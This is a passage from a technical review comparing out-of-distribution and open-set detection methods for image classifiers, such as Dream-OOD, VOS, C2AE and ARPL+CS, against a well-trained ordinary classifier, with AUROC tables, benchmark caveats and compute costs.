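Du and colleagues describe Dream-OOD as needing only the known images and their class names, but it also relies on Stable Diffusion. That model's 5 billion training images almost certainly include plants, kitchens, streets and woven cloth, which are in the tests but not in the classifier's labelled data. MOOD's pretraining on ImageNet-21k raises the same problem.

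An experiment by Du and colleagues suggests that this knowledge isn't enough to explain the results. They prompted Stable Diffusion with the names of the 900 ImageNet classes outside ImageNet-100. Training on the resulting images gave an average AUROC of 0.878 on ImageNet-100, lower than training with Dream-OOD (0.920) or without synthetic images (0.895). Dream-OOD's images near the edge of the known classes helped more than realistic images of other classes.

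However, the experiment doesn't rule out that the web data helped. Dream-OOD still relies on Stable Diffusion to turn an unusual vector into a plausible photograph, and a model trained on fewer subjects might turn the same vector into a distorted jellyfish. A cleaner test would use unknown classes that first appeared after the generator's training data was collected, as Ren and colleagues did with newly discovered bacteria.

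A generator trained on a broad range of web photographs is useful for a system that will classify everyday photographs. It is less useful for classifying drone signals or bacterial DNA, because web photographs contain little information about how a new drone or bacterium would appear in those data.

### Real outliers

An alternative to generating outliers is to collect real ones. Kong and Ramanan tested both approaches with the 200 TinyImageNet classes as the known data. They trained or tuned each detector on outliers from one of four datasets (CIFAR-10, SVHN, MNIST and Cityscapes) and tested it on all four.

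A classifier trained on the pixels of known images and CIFAR-10 outliers had an AUROC of 0.999 on other CIFAR-10 images but 0.101 on MNIST digits, which it ranked as more familiar than nearly all the known images. It had learned to recognise CIFAR-10 rather than unfamiliar images in general. Training on features instead of pixels raised the AUROC on MNIST to 0.916, and adding generated features raised it to 0.990.

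Training on real outlier features alone gave an average of 0.918 across all the combinations. Adding fakes raised the average to 0.984, and training on fakes alone, with the real outliers used only to select the discriminator, gave the same result. However, this was an outlier-added test, so the unknowns were comparatively easy to detect.

The result was different for street scenes. Fakes alone gave 0.709, real outlier pixels alone gave 0.861, and both together gave 0.885. The real outliers came from the same kind of photographs as the test unknowns, so they were much better examples of what the detector would face.

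The combined method needed real outliers from relatively few labelled photographs. It scored 0.761 with 10 photographs, 0.849 with 50 and 0.891 with 200, and did not improve with more. Fakes alone beat real outliers alone with 10 photographs, but real outliers were ahead by 50.

In object detection, VOS scored 0.887, close to the 0.902 reached with real outliers. The size of the gap is uncertain because the two methods also used different losses and VOS's score varied by 0.012 between runs. Using real outliers took more work, since Du and colleagues had to remove every image that overlapped with the known classes. Sampling features avoids that step, but the samples may not resemble the unknowns that turn up later.

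## Do these methods reject unknown classes better than a well-trained ordinary classifier?

These methods mostly do not beat a well-trained ordinary classifier on the usual class-split tests. Vaze and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier, with no decoder or synthetic unknowns, for longer and with better techniques, and it had a higher average AUROC than any published method in their comparison. Earlier methods had looked much stronger partly because researchers compared them with a classifier trained for only 30 epochs (passes through the training data).

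However, Vaze and colleagues retrained only some of the rival methods. They did not retest reconstruction, so their results are stronger evidence against GAN images than against reconstruction. Some generative methods have also outperformed an ordinary classifier in tests outside the usual class splits.

### Published scores on class-split tests

The table gives AUROCs for both families of methods. Vaze and colleagues collected most of these figures and trained the models in the last four rows themselves. VGG32 is the small network with nine convolutional layers that Neal and colleagues used, and WRN is Wide-ResNet, a larger network. OpenHybrid trains a normalizing flow on a classifier's features and rejects images with a low likelihood. RPL is the earlier version of ARPL, the method based on reciprocal points, and "CS" stands for ARPL's synthetic confusing samples.

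| Method | Network | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR+10 | CIFAR+50 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax threshold | VGG32 | 0.978 | 0.886 | 0.677 | 0.816 | 0.805 | 0.577 |
| OpenMax | VGG32 | 0.981 | 0.894 | 0.695 | 0.817 | 0.796 | 0.576 |
| G-OpenMax variant | VGG32 | 0.984 | 0.896 | 0.675 | 0.827 | 0.819 | 0.580 |
| Counterfactual images | VGG32 | 0.988 | 0.910 | 0.699 | 0.838 | 0.827 | 0.586 |
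| CROSR | VGG32 with side branches | 0.991 | 0.899 | not listed | not listed | not listed | 0.589 |
| C2AE | VGG32 | 0.989 | 0.922 | 0.895 | 0.955 | 0.937 | 0.748 |
| CGDL's adversarial successor | Its own | 0.995 | 0.968 | 0.953 | 0.965 | 0.961 | 0.770 |
| OpenHybrid | VGG32 | 0.995 | 0.947 | 0.950 | 0.962 | 0.955 | 0.793 |
| PROSER | WRN-28-10 | not listed | 0.943 | 0.891 | 0.960 | 0.953 | 0.693 |
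| RPL | VGG32 | 0.993 | 0.951 | 0.861 | 0.856 | 0.850 | 0.702 |
| RPL | WRN-40-4 | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.901 | 0.976 | 0.968 | 0.809 |
| ARPL | VGG32 | 0.996 | 0.963 | 0.901 | 0.965 | 0.943 | 0.762 |
| ARPL+CS | VGG32 | 0.997 | 0.967 | 0.910 | 0.971 | 0.951 | 0.782 |
| Counterfactual images, retrained | VGG32 | 0.985 | 0.899 | 0.872 | 0.911 | 0.903 | 0.626 |
| ARPL+CS, retrained | VGG32 | 0.992 | 0.968 | 0.939 | 0.981 | 0.967 | 0.825 |
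| Softmax threshold, retrained | VGG32 | 0.986 | 0.960 | 0.901 | 0.956 | 0.940 | 0.827 |
| Highest class score, retrained | VGG32 | 0.993 | 0.971 | 0.936 | 0.979 | 0.965 | 0.830 |

The published scores suggest steady progress, from 0.677 to about 0.95 on CIFAR-10. But most rows differ in more than the method.

The first row comes from Neal and colleagues' 2018 paper, and many later researchers, including Oza and Patel, copied it. According to Vaze and colleagues, that paper's public code trains every model for 30 epochs. When they trained the same network for 100 epochs on TinyImageNet, a softmax threshold reached 0.689 instead of 0.577. That gain is about twelve times the 0.009 that counterfactual images had added.

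The choice of network also affects the scores. RPL scored 0.856 on CIFAR+10 with VGG32 and 0.976 with a Wide-ResNet, and its score on TinyImageNet rose from 0.702 to 0.809 with the same change. PROSER also used a Wide-ResNet, so part of its lead over the methods that used VGG32 may come from the network.

The same method can score very differently when different researchers test it, as C2AE did. Moon and colleagues, who tested every method on the same class splits, measured ARPL+CS at 0.819 on CIFAR-10, not 0.910. Errors can also arise when scores are copied from one paper to another. Vaze and colleagues list PROSER at 0.853 on CIFAR+50, but the PROSER paper reports 0.953, which the table uses.

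Some of the gains are too small to be meaningful. On MNIST, CROSR scored 0.991 and counterfactual images 0.988, each with a standard deviation of 0.004. On SVHN, CROSR scored lower than counterfactual images, at 0.899 ± 0.018 against 0.910 ± 0.010. Yoshihashi and colleagues acknowledge that CROSR's improvements fall within the error bars, and claim only that it performs as well as GAN-based methods or slightly better, without synthetic training data.

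Rows from the same researchers and the same network are safer to compare. ARPL+CS differs from ARPL only in adding synthetic unknowns, called confusing samples, which raised AUROC by 0.001 to 0.020. When Vaze and colleagues ran both methods, the AUROC of each varied by about 0.016 between class splits on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. The synthetic unknowns may have helped a little, but the choice of held-out classes mattered about as much.

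### Training the ordinary classifier properly

Vaze and colleagues found that AUROC rises with accuracy on the known classes, with a correlation of 0.95 across three methods and the standard datasets. They then used standard techniques to improve an ordinary classifier's accuracy. The table shows the effect on TinyImageNet, where the classifier has 20 known classes.

| Training | Accuracy on known classes | AUROC |
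|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs, softmax threshold | 64.3% | 0.689 |
| 100 epochs, highest class score | 64.3% | 0.696 |
| 200 epochs, smoother learning-rate schedule | 77.7% | 0.748 |
| Stronger random distortion of training images | 79.8% | 0.766 |
| 600 epochs | 82.5% | 0.782 |
| Gradual start and label smoothing | 84.2% | 0.830 |
| Five such classifiers combined | 85.3% | 0.840 |

With label smoothing, a classifier no longer minimizes its training loss by being completely certain. Vaze and colleagues chose the strength of the smoothing and of the image distortions by accuracy on held-out images of known classes. They needed no examples of unknowns, whereas OpenGAN requires them to choose its discriminator.

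Vaze and colleagues also replaced the softmax threshold with a threshold on the highest class score before softmax. Softmax gives the same probabilities to an image of a known digit and an image of an unknown digit whose class scores are all 4 lower. If their highest scores are 5 and 1, a threshold of 3 accepts the known digit and rejects the unknown one. They found that training makes the features of known images grow more than those of unknown images, and softmax cancels much of this difference. On CIFAR-10, the change raised the AUROC from 0.901 to 0.936. In the 100-epoch model, however, softmax did slightly better on a measure that combines rejection with correct classification (0.514 against 0.507).

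It is less clear why better classification should improve rejection. Vaze and colleagues argue that a more accurate classifier tends to be better calibrated, so its low confidence is a more reliable warning. But calibration describes how well confidence matches accuracy on known classes, so good calibration guarantees nothing about images from other classes. The evidence that better classification improves rejection is mainly the correlation between the two, which was weaker across different kinds of network trained on ImageNet (0.88 for hard unknowns and 0.63 for easy ones).

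Better training also helped counterfactual images, whose score rose from 0.699 to 0.872 on CIFAR-10. But in all six tests, the classifier trained with these synthetic unknowns still rejected real ones less well than a softmax threshold on the retrained ordinary classifier, with a gap of 0.201 on TinyImageNet. Vaze and colleagues improved only the final stage, in which the classifier trains on the generated images, so a better generator might have changed the result. The longer training may also have helped the network learn signs of generation, as Gao and colleagues found with drone signals.

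The retrained ARPL+CS, which combines reciprocal points with confusing samples, showed no visible advantage over the highest class score of an equally well-trained classifier. The average difference between them was 0.0003.

The evidence on reconstruction is less direct. The strong baseline beat CROSR's published scores on all three tests where they exist, and C2AE's on all six. But Vaze and colleagues copied the CROSR and C2AE scores instead of retraining the models, so this experiment doesn't show what a decoder would add to the better classifier. C2AE could improve or get worse, because its frozen encoder would separate the known classes better but might discard more of the detail that the decoder needs.

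On CIFAR-10, CGDL's adversarial successor and OpenHybrid have higher published scores than the strong baseline (0.953 and 0.950 against 0.936). Vaze and colleagues got much lower scores when they tried to reproduce OpenHybrid. They think this is because its developers used about ten times as many epochs and ten times as many images per training step.

### Unknown birds and aircraft

In CIFAR+10, the known classes are vehicles and the unknown ones are animals such as bees and porcupines. Vaze and colleagues point out that a model could reject the animals based on low-level differences rather than class. They built the Semantic Shift Benchmark to reduce this problem. Three of its four datasets contain only birds, only cars or only aircraft, so known and unknown images differ mainly in the details that define a class.

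They also graded the unknowns by difficulty. An easy unknown aircraft comes from a manufacturer with no aircraft among the known classes. The hardest belong to the same family as a known aircraft, such as an A330-300 when the A330-200 is known. For birds, they measured similarity using labelled attributes such as bill shape and breast colour. For ImageNet, they used the distance between classes in its category hierarchy.

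The table gives AUROCs for the highest class score and for ARPL with improved training but no synthetic unknowns.

| Known data | ARPL, easy unknowns | Highest score, easy | ARPL, hard unknowns | Highest score, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 0.835 | 0.883 | 0.755 | 0.793 |
| Aircraft | 0.870 | 0.907 | 0.777 | 0.823 |
| ImageNet | 0.793 | 0.787 | 0.740 | 0.728 |

The ordinary classifier did better on birds and aircraft and slightly worse on ImageNet. Its scores on the hard unknowns are still low, so good training doesn't solve the problem.

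Vaze and colleagues also tried adding the GAN's confusing samples. This took so much memory that a 12 GB graphics card could process only two images at a time. After a week of training on four larger cards, the method did slightly worse than ARPL without the samples. They tested no reconstruction methods on this benchmark. The benchmark would probably be difficult for pixel reconstruction, since an autoencoder that can rebuild one variant of an aircraft should also be able to rebuild a slightly longer one.

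The ImageNet tests also raise doubts about openness, the class count that C2AE uses to set its threshold. Increasing the number of unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered AUROC by only about 0.006, while choosing unknown classes closer to the known ones lowered it by 0.05 to 0.06.

### Near and far unknowns on a common benchmark

OpenOOD is a shared set of datasets, code and published results for comparing detectors. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extended it to ImageNet and tested nearly 40 methods. The benchmark separates near unknowns, which resemble the known data, from far ones. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, the near unknowns are objects from CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and the far ones are digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, the developers grouped datasets by how difficult they were for detectors, so "near" partly means "difficult" there.

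OpenOOD also removes the advantage some earlier methods got from having their settings tuned on test images. Zhang and colleagues name OpenGAN's paper among those that did this. The benchmark provides separate unknowns for tuning, from classes that don't appear in the test. Its first version was flawed because some outliers available for training came from the same classes as the test unknowns.

No method performed best on every dataset. Stronger distortion of the training images helped, which agrees with Vaze and colleagues' results. Zhang and colleagues also tested detectors on altered images of known classes, such as a blurry dog, that the system should still accept. These images were a serious problem for all current approaches, and would be a particularly relevant test for reconstruction error.

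Few of the methods in the cross-method table appear in the latest comparisons. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) lists 22 earlier methods, including OpenMax, OpenGAN and ViM, which uses a linear form of feature reconstruction. It omits CROSR, C2AE, G-OpenMax and counterfactual images, so its comparison does not show how pixel reconstruction or GAN images rank against a strong classifier.

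*RankOOD* (2025) reports results for OpenMax with ImageNet classes as the known data. The figures appear to be OpenOOD's standard error rate, the percentage of known images that a detector rejects when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unknowns, so lower is better.

| Unknown images | Group | Softmax | OpenMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (from the Semantic Shift Benchmark) | Near | 66.0 | 72.4 |
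| NINCO | Near | 43.7 | 54.6 |
| iNaturalist species | Far | 26.5 | 24.5 |
| Textures | Far | 44.6 | 36.8 |
| OpenImage-O | Far | 35.2 | 38.0 |

OpenMax did worse than softmax on both near datasets and better on two of the three far ones, with its largest gain on textures. CROSR and G-OpenMax reuse its Weibull models, so they may have the same weakness on near unknowns.

In the experiments that introduced CSSR, OpenGAN scored higher than softmax on both kinds of unknown. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, OpenGAN scored 0.897 when the unknowns came from CIFAR-100 and 0.959 when they were house numbers. Softmax scored 0.863 and 0.906, and CSSR scored 0.921 and 0.991. But the experimenters chose OpenGAN's discriminator using the test unknowns, which probably inflated its scores, and they copied the softmax figures from an earlier paper.

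*Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) introduces SynOOD, which generates unknowns close to the known classes. It reports that SynOOD gets the best results on OpenOOD's far unknowns, but that classifiers trained on all of ImageNet's 1.2 million images are typically stronger on near ones. The comparison is unequal because SynOOD used only 50,000 of those images. Still, generating unknowns near the boundary did not make SynOOD the best method on near unknowns.

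### What pretrained encoders have changed

Many recent detectors start from a large pretrained model. CLIP, for example, was trained to match images with captions from the web, so a developer can compare a photograph with the names of the known classes without training a classifier. Some detectors also compare the photograph with "negative texts", words that describe none of the known classes. These words serve much the same purpose as synthetic unknowns, without requiring generated images.

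*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports AUROCs for one such detector on OpenOOD. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, it scored 1.000 on MNIST digits and 0.918 on CIFAR-100. With ImageNet as the known data, it scored 0.967 on textures but 0.842 on NINCO, one of the near datasets.

Such models can therefore now reject far unknowns easily, but near ones remain difficult. With CIFAR-100 as the known data and CIFAR-10 as the unknown, the CLIP detector scored 0.842. Vaze and colleagues got 0.832 on the same pair using the highest class score of a strong classifier trained on CIFAR-100. The two test procedures may differ slightly, but the web data evidently gave no large advantage there.

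Pretraining can also expose a model to the classes later treated as unknown, as in MOOD's tests. In Vaze and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, a vision transformer did better than expected from its accuracy, but its developers had pretrained it on some of the classes that served as unknowns. For birds, cars and aircraft, Vaze and colleagues avoided this problem by starting from a network trained without labels on photographs of places, because ImageNet contains classes from all three datasets.

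### The case for generative methods

The best evidence against Vaze and colleagues comes from experiments that add a generative method to an already good classifier. CSSR's autoencoders raised AUROC when added to a frozen ImageNet network, and VOS's synthetic features raised it in object detection. The CSSR comparison used a softmax baseline, so a threshold on the highest class score before softmax might have closed part of the gap. That objection doesn't apply to VOS, because its baseline was an energy score, which is nearly the same as the highest class score.

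VOS compares less favourably on whole images. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, Vaze and colleagues' method averaged 0.951 over six outlier datasets, while VOS's published average was 0.941. Vaze and colleagues' classifier had trained with stronger image distortions, so the difference does not show that the synthetic features were useless.

An ordinary classifier also misses some unknown inputs because of how it was trained. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, Vaze and colleagues' model detected CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC of 0.777 but pure noise with an AUROC of only 0.735. Reconstruction could help, since a one-class support vector machine caught noise better on CROSR's network than on an ordinary one. But operators who only need to catch noise could use simpler checks.

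Unlike an ordinary classifier, reconstruction and likelihood methods can also work without class labels. This matters for tasks such as finding floods in satellite images, but less for open-set recognition, where the known classes have labels by definition. A developer without labels can also compare an image's pretrained features with those of known images instead of using reconstruction.

The case for these methods is stronger on data that differ from web photographs. Ren and colleagues' likelihood ratio beat a softmax threshold on bacterial DNA, and the adapted C2AE beat one on acoustic scenes. Neither study compared its method with a classifier trained as Vaze and colleagues recommend. Some of the techniques Vaze and colleagues recommend, such as rotating or recolouring images, have no obvious equivalent for DNA.

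Results on photographs may not carry over to other kinds of image either. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) evaluates detectors on both OpenOOD and OpenMIBOOD, a benchmark of medical images. It searches for new settings on each benchmark because most of the methods were designed and tuned on natural images.

### Training and test costs

The table compares what each method adds to an ordinary classifier. Vaze and colleagues measured the TinyImageNet times on one graphics card, and the ImageNet times come from the CSSR experiments.

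| Method | Extra training | Work for each test image |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class score | None | One classifier run |
| CROSR | Decoder, trained with the classifier | One run of a network with side branches |
| C2AE | Decoder, trained after the classifier | One encoder run and one decoder run per known class |
| Counterfactual images | GAN, encoder, a search for each image and a second round of classifier training | One classifier run |
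| PROSER | Little | One classifier run |
| ARPL+CS | 7.5 hours per TinyImageNet split, against 2.5 for an ordinary classifier | One classifier run |
| CSSR | 225 hours on ImageNet, against 140, or 8 extra hours with a frozen network | One run with an autoencoder for each known class |
| OpenGAN on features | 1 extra hour on ImageNet with a frozen network | One classifier run and a discriminator |
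| Graham and colleagues' diffusion method | A diffusion model of the known data | 5,050 network runs |

On CIFAR-10, CROSR took 77% longer than softmax at test time with the plain network, but only 15% longer with DenseNet (72.4 milliseconds per image against 63.2).

Synthetic unknowns usually add no computation at test time, but they can make training slower and harder to tune. Methods that work on features avoid most of these problems because they don't have to generate images or retrain the whole network.

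The strong baseline needs 600 epochs of training, while Neal and colleagues used 30. The longer training took only 2.5 hours on TinyImageNet. Combining five classifiers raised the AUROC on that dataset from 0.830 to 0.840 but took about five times as much computation in both training and testing.
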